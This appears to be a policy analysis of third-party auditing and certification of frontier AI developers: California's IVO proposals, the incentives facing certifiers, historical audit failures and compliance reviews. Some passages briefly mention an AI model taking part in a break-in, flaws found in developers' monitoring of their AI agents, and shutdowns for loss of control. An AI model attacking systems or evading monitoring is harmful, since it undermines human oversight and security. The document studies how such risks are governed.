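| Legal effect of a good result | Relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive | None of its own | No protection in the audit provisions | No protection in the sponsors' summary | Helps to show compliance |

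Passing an audit doesn't excuse a developer from publishing its safety framework under any of these designs. In California, a developer that hires an IVO must still publish what SB 53 requires, and Illinois requires both a published framework and an audit. In practice, however, certificates could replace disclosure if a developer published only the legal minimum and used an IVO's approval to deflect requests for more.

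### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

Newsom was considering a stricter system nine days after he signed SB 813. In his September order, he asked the Government Operations Agency to study whether large developers should have to host IVOs in their offices, and whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. He also asked about a "kill switch" for dangerous models and a broader definition of the incidents that developers must report.

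The agency answered in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the Governor released on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Gillian Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report, and its proposals resemble the regulatory market that she and Jack Clark had designed.

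According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu's reporting, IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess developers continually with sufficient access to their models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. The agency also recommends considering whether officials should assign IVOs to developers, so that no developer could pick its own.

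This would change nearly every answer in the SB 813 column of the table. The state would write the code, developers would have to undergo assessment, and officials would see whatever the assessors chose to report about the model weights, including details useful to a thief. The Governor's list of main recommendations doesn't include a duty to publish the IVOs' findings.

The recommendations aren't binding. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on December 7, 2026, and could then introduce bills to adopt them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

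### Why officials should see the full findings

Officials with the right powers could act on a safety finding themselves. When METR found a weakness in Anthropic's argument, it could recommend a change and publish its criticism, but Anthropic decided what to do about it. A regulator could order a developer to close an open route to its weights, or delay a release until the route was closed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such powers in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model failed to meet high safety standards. To make that decision well, officials would need the test results themselves, because a redacted report might leave out the fact on which the decision depends.

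A regulator could also warn one developer about a problem found at another. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, but it was not required to. A regulator with the technical details of OpenAI's case could have asked every developer's assessor to run the same search within days, without telling the public or any attackers which software vulnerability the models had used.

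Assessors would have a reason to be careful, too. An IVO that wrote a glowing public summary of an alarming private report would know that officials could compare the two. They could also compare IVOs with each other, and might notice that one had never found a serious problem at any of its clients. A member of the public who saw only the certificates could not tell whether those clients were unusually safe or the IVO was unusually lenient.

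Legislators would also benefit. Ziosi and her colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. With unredacted findings from several developers, a legislature would know which safeguards had failed and how. Companies have an obvious interest in leaving those details out of their public reports.

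These are good arguments for giving the state more information than it gets now. That doesn't require telling the public less, since officials can read an unredacted report whether or not the developer also publishes a redacted one. The case for replacing publication with government access also assumes that officials will understand the findings, keep them safe and act on them fairly.

### Can a state agency judge the findings?

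Business groups doubted California's expertise even before anyone proposed sending it unredacted findings. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough to write standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. The Assembly committee suggested more staff or specialist working groups. Legislators eventually dropped the commission and told the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups add expertise, but some of their members will work for companies that the IVOs may assess.

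Checking AI companies can be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A regulator that wanted to repeat the analysis would have to pay for access or accept it free from the company under investigation.

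California's November recommendations include a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, which would fund a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators intended the cluster partly for safety testing, so it could reduce officials' dependence on developers' computers. But it wouldn't pay the salaries of people who can interpret the results, and the state has to compete for them with the companies it regulates. Among the contributors to Ziosi's report, Michael Chen has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

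Defenders of government access can reply that officials don't need to repeat every test. A small team could read the IVOs' reports, ask for evidence when something looked wrong, and commission a second assessor in difficult cases. Financial regulators rely on private auditors in a similar way. This seems feasible for a handful of frontier developers, and it would take the state much less work than designing the tests. But under the November recommendations, the state must also set baseline standards and decide when a model is dangerous enough to shut down, which would overstretch a small team hired to read reports.

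### Leaks and theft

A foreign intelligence service that gained access to a government archive of unredacted findings would learn where several developers were weakest. It would have to break into each company separately to get the same information from the developers themselves. Government agencies lose data too, and officials who leave for jobs in industry take their knowledge with them.

Public-records laws are the easiest part of this problem to fix. Illinois exempts from disclosure unredacted audit reports, auditors' notes, and reports on risks from internal use. Only staff who need the information can see the internal-use reports. An exemption prevents journalists and competitors from obtaining a document through a records request, but it doesn't protect the document from hackers.

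The state could reduce the danger by not keeping copies. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive documents on the premises, and the same rule could apply to officials. They would lose some of the benefits of full access, since it is hard to compare developers' findings that are kept in different buildings. A reasonable compromise would be for the state to hold most of the findings and leave the most dangerous details, such as working methods of attack, with the developer, where officials could inspect them. SB 53 provides a precedent for leaving details with developers, since it requires them to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

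The risk of leaks therefore seems to justify care with the most sensitive passages, but not withholding the findings from officials altogether. If developers keep the most dangerous details to themselves, that also weakens one argument for giving government access instead of publishing, because much of the rest could probably be published with light redactions.

### Political pressure

Officials might be too lenient with developers. Newsom's September order says that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, and a governor would not want to lose them or their taxes. Officials might also be too harsh. CalMatters notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president, that he promoted the recommendations in Washington, and that the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI the week they were released. A future governor could leak an embarrassing finding about a company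 that had funded an opponent, or threaten to shut the company down.

The November recommendations would limit the use of shutdown orders. An order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had happened.

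There is less protection against leniency. A developer can challenge a shutdown order in court, but outsiders can't challenge the state for ignoring a report they haven't seen. If an IVO told officials that a developer's weights were easy to steal, and officials did nothing because an election was approaching, voters might learn of the warning only after a theft. De Mooy's criticism of the secret federal review also applies here, since people can't hold officials to requirements or findings they don't know about.

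Anthropic proposed a partial remedy alongside Amodei's June essay. In the proposal, which the Assembly committee also quotes, an evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish its own opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims about risk. The company later reportedly sought control over what evaluators could publish. If California combined this proposal with its plan to send regulators the full findings, officials could read how an attacker might reach the weights. The public would at least know if the evaluator thought the developer had understated the risk, and reporters could ask the governor what the state had done about it.

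## Whether a certifier paid by the developer can stay independent

The American laws and bills on AI audits let a developer choose and pay its own assessor. An assessor that fails its client may lose the next contract, so competition can reward leniency. Suppose one certifier tries to bribe a developer's employees as part of a security test, succeeds, and refuses to certify the developer. A second certifier never tests for bribery. If the developer mainly wants the certificate, it will hire the second certifier next year, and other developers may do the same, so the stricter certifier loses business even though neither has lied.

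SB 813 and the Illinois law ban fees that depend on the result, which stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the certifier still knows that a satisfied client is more likely to hire it again. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman argues that tough rules are particularly unlikely when a certifier earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

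### Credit rating agencies and the threat to withdraw a license

Scholl bases his objection to Fathom's plan on the example of credit rating agencies, which grade how safe loans and bonds are. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to rate the packages. If an agency employee thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. The ratings stopped matching the risks, and Scholl thinks this contributed directly to the recession that followed.

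According to Scholl, Fathom answers that the government could withdraw the license of an IVO that failed to uphold official safety standards. A lenient IVO would then risk its whole business to please one client. Scholl replies that the government had certified the rating agencies too. The penalties for inflated ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas an agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost market share immediately.

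He finds similar problems in accounting. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after the fraud at Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms because they worry about having too few. California could face the same problem. If it licensed three IVOs and one proved lenient, revoking that license would leave two to assess every frontier developer.

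Scholl also doubts that customers will insist on strict certifiers. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire code because their own building might burn down. A company that buys access to an AI model might prefer a developer with a lenient certifier, because it hopes to get more useful features and much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

The crash had many causes, so the history alone doesn't show how much the agencies' fees mattered. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a more direct test by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that charged those companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake, as Scholl's argument would predict.

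### TRUSTe and the companies that want a seal

A certificate that is easy to get may also attract companies with something to hide, since they may want a seal of approval more than companies that customers already trust. Economists call this adverse selection. It happens when one side of a deal knows something about itself that the other side can't see, and the people who take the deal are disproportionately the ones the other side would rather avoid. For example, people who expect to live a long time are more likely to buy an annuity, which pays them until they die.

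Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for adverse selection among websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, charged up to $7,999 a year and let approved sites display a privacy seal. Edelman checked about half a million of the most popular sites against data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs the site offered to check them for spyware.

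Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a rational visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

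TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and rarely punished anyone. It revoked two certificates in ten years and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later showed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

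Edelman suggests that people are slow to stop trusting a seal like this, so a certifier can keep selling it for years on the reputation of its first members. In January 1998, TRUSTe had 28 members, none of which SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4 percent were rated untrustworthy. (This is lower than the 5.4 percent because it covers all members, including less popular sites.) Edelman had to assume that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

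TRUSTe disputed Edelman's study, objecting that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would err in the other direction. It also said that some of the worst sites Edelman named had left the program or appeared on TRUSTe's list by mistake. SiteAdvisor's criteria did differ from TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But he got a similar result when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, so the difference doesn't seem to come only from certified sites being more complicated.

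The study also contains some evidence that a certifier can be strict even when its clients pay it. A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, charged up to $7,000 a year, yet only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That is too few sites for much confidence, but BBBOnLine did examine applicants in more detail, which took longer and created a backlog. It later closed its privacy program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined, so a strict certifier may not attract many clients.

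A voluntary program such as SB 813's seems more exposed to adverse selection than a compulsory one. A developer with poor security and several pending lawsuits might value an audit it can cite in court more than a careful competitor would. Requiring an audit of every large developer, as Illinois does, removes this selection effect, but the worst developers can still look for the most lenient auditor.

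### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system that Duflo and colleagues studied, the plant hires a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater. The auditor then reports the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

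The rules were already strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

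Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
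- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks, about half of them, earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported under each arrangement with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

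Auditors hired by the plants they inspected greatly underreported pollution. They reported 7 percent of the plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the backchecks showed 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate the auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher than the rate in the backchecks.

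The new arrangement reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. The improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39 percent of auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the backchecks.

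About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cleanup happened almost entirely at the worst polluters. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When readings were more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's electricity cut off over 70 percent of the time. Honest audits were useful partly because the regulator had the power to act on them.

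The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

### What the experiment can't separate

In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors of every treatment plant were randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and subject to backchecks, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that pooled funding alone would work.

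The evidence about two parts of the treatment, the accuracy bonuses and the backchecks, is weaker. The bonuses began in the second year, and reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as they started, with no similar jump in the comparison group. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at one plant in the comparison group reported more accurately at other plants in that group, perhaps because they realized they might be checked there too.

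Duflo and colleagues think random assignment, central payment, backchecks and an adequate fee depend on each other. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if a central pool paid the fee. Without backchecks, a randomly assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor would struggle to do the work.

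An AI version would need something to replace the backchecks, because two teams trying to break a model's safeguards may find different weaknesses even if both are careful. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get nearly the same number. A second team could repeat some of the first team's tests with the same model, tools and budget. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For example, a regulator could arrange for a developer to leave a harmless decoy file where an intruder could reach it, and see whether the certifier noticed.

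### The stability declaration at Brumadinho

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, kept waste from an iron mine behind an 86-meter dam near the town of Brumadinho. Vale said that the Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable twice in 2018, on June 13 after a periodic safety review and on September 26 after a regular inspection.

TÜV SÜD's own audit was much less reassuring. Engineers express a dam's margin as a factor of safety, roughly its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) puts the audit's figure at 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which water can't escape from the waste quickly enough to relieve the pressure. The calculation depended on unreliable water-pressure readings, and none of the instruments for detecting movement inside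 the dam had been installed correctly. The auditors also didn't know what might trigger liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength that makes wet waste flow and would cause the whole dam to fail at once.

The audit report nevertheless certified that the dam was sound and met the minimum legal requirements for stability, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2019). It also noted cracks in the drainage channels and recommended a new system to detect tiny soil movements. Vale maintains that the dam's safety factor was above the Brazilian reference value.

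The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019. Several months later, Mining Journal reported that about 250 people had died and 21 were still missing.

Prosecutors alleged that Vale executives had pressured a TÜV SÜD engineer to declare the dam stable "or risk losing the contract", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If that is true, Vale made explicit a threat that other certifiers may only imagine. TÜV SÜD has said that the declaration described the dam's condition at the time it went to Vale and came with a very comprehensive report. This partly answers any complaint from Vale, which had the report. But newspapers described the report's warnings only in February 2019, too late for people living below the dam to ask about them.

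Later in 2019, Brazilian police formally accused six people from TÜV SÜD and seven from Vale of covering up structural dangers. A criminal case against both companies followed in Brazil. People affected by the collapse and two aid and human-rights groups also filed complaints with prosecutors in Munich, accusing TÜV SÜD of failing to stop its subsidiary from issuing the declaration, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Accusations don't establish liability, so Brumadinho is better evidence of the pressure on a certifier than of the consequences for a certifier that gives in to it.

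### The certificate for PIP's breast implants

TÜV Rheinland, a separate German company, certified the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The certificate covered PIP's quality management system and the file describing the implant's design, according to *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a summary by the law firm CMS. PIP was filling implants with industrial-grade silicone, which was much cheaper than medical-grade silicone and more dangerous to patients. The scandal broke in 2010 (Hielard and Taix, 2018).

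TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, but it might have caught the fraud anyway. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes French appeal judges who thought TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorized supplier and the number of implants it made. Making that comparison required access to PIP's purchase records but no technical expertise.

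But TÜV Rheinland may have had no duty to look at those records. The company's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* points out that the European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers like it had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine products or read a manufacturer's business records. French criminal courts also treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud.

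French civil courts disagreed for years about what it owed:

- In November 2013, a commercial court ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate patients and distributors.
- In July 2015, an appeals court overturned that ruling, and hundreds of women had to repay the damages they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).
- In January 2017, another ruling awarded 20,000 women provisional payments of €3,000 each, or €60 million in total (DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017)).
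- In October 2018, France's highest court ordered a retrial of the case that TÜV Rheinland had won in 2015.
- In February 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered payments of €3,000 each in a case brought by more than 13,000 women.
- In May 2021, a French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving 2,700 women (DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021)).

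In the PIP breast implant case, the Versailles appeals court ruled that TÜV Rheinland couldn't be blamed for not taking extra measures such as surprise visits. France's highest court was still issuing decisions in the case in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

This case is weaker evidence than Brumadinho of the influence of fees. PIP deceived its certifier, and an honest inspector paid by a government could also have missed the fraud with such a narrow task. The case does show how slow and uncertain liability can be. A certifier deciding in 2005 whether to check purchase records could hardly have known whether skipping them would cost it nothing or, more than a decade later, tens of millions of euros.

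### Changing who pays and who chooses

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for AI evaluators, so that developers don't pay them directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A pool would prevent a developer from withholding payment after a bad report. But if developers still chose their evaluators, lenient evaluators would still get more work.

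Fixed fees also leave a developer free to choose another certifier next time. They do stop certifiers from undercutting each other until nobody can afford to do the tests, as seems to have happened among environmental auditors in Gujarat. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would collect payment upfront, so a bank couldn't avoid the fee by rejecting the rating, but it could still take its next package of loans to another agency.

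Rotation limits how long a certifier can depend on one client. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for company auditors after Enron, but Congress didn't adopt it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit before the experiment, and its auditors still reported false results. An auditor who loses one plant after three years can use a reputation for leniency to win another. Rotation would also be expensive in frontier AI, where a new certifier might need months to understand a developer's systems.

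Having someone other than the developer choose the certifier deals with the problem more directly, because the certifier gains no future work by pleasing the client. California's November 2026 recommendations include having the state consider this approach. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve Fathom's IVOs. An IVO that spent a year inventing a better way to detect stolen weights would get no more clients than one that had invented nothing. But he also thinks that without random assignment, IVOs would do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

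Certifiers could compete for the approval of whoever assigns the work. Auditors in Gujarat couldn't win business from plants by being lenient, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. California could similarly give more assignments to independent verification organizations (IVOs) that found planted weaknesses or whose results held up when a second team repeated the tests. This would still give IVOs some reason to improve their methods, provided officials could measure quality well. If officials measured it badly, IVOs would learn to score well, perhaps without getting much better at verification.

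Frontier AI also has so few developers and qualified assessors that random assignment might not be very random, especially after officials exclude assessors with conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings, where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. A three-year assignment, for example, would let an IVO learn about a developer's security without worrying each year about renewal, but it would also leave the developer with a bad IVO for longer. Officials could also favor a company by assigning it a lenient assessor.

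### Punishing a certifier afterward

Edelman proposes holding certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe could largely ignore its mistakes, since its terms told users not to rely on its certificates. A liable certifier would have to weigh the fee for passing a doubtful client against what it might later owe the people harmed.

Holding certifiers liable works best when the harm is frequent and the certifier can afford to pay for it. The damages from an AI catastrophe could bankrupt most of the organizations that now assess AI, and beyond that point a larger loss makes no difference to the certifier. Liability could also encourage certifiers to promise less. TÜV Rheinland defended itself partly by saying that it had never agreed to check the PIP breast implants. An AI certifier worried about lawsuits might likewise agree to check a developer's written security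 policy but not whether anyone could steal the model's weights.

A government can revoke a certifier's license more quickly than a court can award damages, and without waiting for a catastrophe. But somebody has to discover that the certifier was lenient. Gujarat's regulator believed auditors' reports were inaccurate and could already decertify dishonest auditors, yet it mostly gave the reports only a formal review. The threat of losing a license becomes more credible if officials regularly repeat some of the certifier's tests, or if outsiders can read its findings and object.

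### AI assessors who refuse payment

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page, so an assessor can evidently raise substantial money without charging the companies it examines. However, METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

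Refusing payment hasn't made METR entirely independent, because it still needs developers to give it access. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the companies will want to keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind California's auditor laws, has heard evaluators say that they "have to be careful" for the same reason, and she wonders what they avoid saying.

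Anthropic kept working with METR after METR's critical 2025 review, and developers have since let METR publicize security flaws too. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. It later reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. In October, it described weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that a METR employee and a Redwood researcher had found over three weeks. This record is reassuring about the criticisms METR published, but it doesn't rule out that METR softened others or decided not to ask for certain documents.

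Personal ties create a different problem. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models.

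If officials assigned METR to a developer and gave it a legal right to return, its staff would have less reason to worry about being invited back. They would still have friends, spouses and former colleagues at the companies they assess. Assessors can disclose these ties and keep staff who have them off the relevant cases, but a strict ban on hiring anyone with connections to a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

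## Whether passing a code shows that a developer is safe

Even a certifier with no reason to please a developer can tell readers only that the developer passed its checks. A pass might mean that the developer followed its own safety framework, that it met a code someone else wrote, or that the risk from its models is acceptably low. Most readers care about the risk, which is also the hardest of the three to check.

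### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer's framework says, "Before releasing a model, the safety team will test whether it can help attack a power grid and will report the result to the chief executive." The team finds that the model can plan most of an attack and reports this to the chief executive, who releases the model anyway. The developer has followed its framework, because the clause doesn't require anyone to act on the result. It could also meet an outside code that required only a test and a report to management. An assessor who judged the risk rather than compliance would presumably have objected to the release.

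A developer can also break its framework without making anyone less safe. Suppose staff skip the two-approval rule when they copy the weights of an old model that anyone can already download. An auditor has to record a violation, even though the lapse gives a thief no access they didn't already have.

A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and the safeguards limit the risk enough. Illinois requires only compliance audits, but the FRONTIER Act bill would add a judgment of adequacy for the largest developers. Both kinds of reviewer have to find out what the developer did, but an adequacy reviewer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two careful reviewers could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact.

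### Checking a developer against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how a developer could voluntarily commission a compliance review. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, and two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

Nobody seems ideally qualified to conduct compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including consultants, law firms and security auditors. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review. A developer could hire both an accounting firm and an evaluator, but this would complicate the contracts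 and cause some confusion about who is responsible for the result.

The reviewer's conclusions also depend on what evidence it sees. To check the two-approval rule, a reviewer could start with an organization chart showing who may approve a copy. Request tickets would show whether approvals took place, and watching an employee make a copy might reveal that people routinely approve requests without reading them. Only the system's logs would reveal copies that nobody had requested. Each step gives the reviewer better grounds for a pass, but also more information that could leak.

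Homewood and colleagues combine the choices into three packages, which the table summarizes.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and infrastructure |
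| Requirements | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the developer fails | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it fixes a few key areas | Some actions wait until it fixes a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

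They think leading developers could manage either of the two lighter packages for a first review. Under the minimalist package, an accounting firm could read some charts and minutes, and the developer could then announce that it had been reviewed, even if no one had checked any requests to copy the weights. The middle package is closest to a certificate, since the public gets only the result, while business customers, industry bodies and government get a summary. Even the comprehensive package would give the public less than Illinois will require.

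### Turning promises into things a reviewer can check

A reviewer often can't check a framework as it stands. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, to remain accurate after release. They suggest breaking this aim into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether someone reviews the threats every quarter, and whether the team meets after each release.

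Two reviewers are much more likely to agree about whether a meeting took place than about whether a safety case is accurate. But a developer could hold every required meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case. More specific requirements therefore make a pass a more reliable record of what the developer did, but can also make it less informative about the danger.

Some promises are so vague that a developer cannot break them. Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so it would comply whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that specify when the developer must consult an expert. They also recommend asking reviewers to list the promises that are too vague to check. With that list, the public would be less impressed by a developer that passed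 thirty vague requirements.

### What compliance reviews could achieve, and at what cost

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make developers follow their frameworks more closely. Studies in other fields have found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A company's board would also learn whether staff were following the framework. Evidence that competitors are keeping their promises could reduce the pressure to rush, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

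Reviews also have drawbacks. A reviewer's notes could help a thief, and one study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers would have to pay fees and take staff away from other work. Employees who feared retaliation or a lawsuit might choose their words carefully. A reviewer could also reach the wrong verdict, and a mistaken pass would give the company and the public a false sense of security.

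They believe developers can manage these problems with ordinary audit practices, such as tracking which files a reviewer opens and interviewing staff anonymously. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from banks, factories and other established industries. Seven months later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about compliance with frontier safety frameworks. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but it mainly judged arguments about risk rather than compliance.

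### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer can also seek certification to a code that it didn't write, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that Hadfield and Clark criticized for leaving the technical detail to each company. The standard sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organization runs its work on AI. ISO describes the standard's approach as "risk-based" and "process-oriented".

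Under the text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the company must:

- decide which parts of its work the management system covers;
- set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
- assess the possible consequences of its AI for itself, for individuals and for society;
- choose controls, compare them with a reference list, and justify any it leaves out;
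- get its own management to approve the risks that remain.

An auditor can check that a company set its risk criteria properly, documented its decisions and obtained approval, and that the system runs as described. But the company chooses how much risk to accept. One developer might refuse to release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and another might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance. Both could pass if they had followed these steps.

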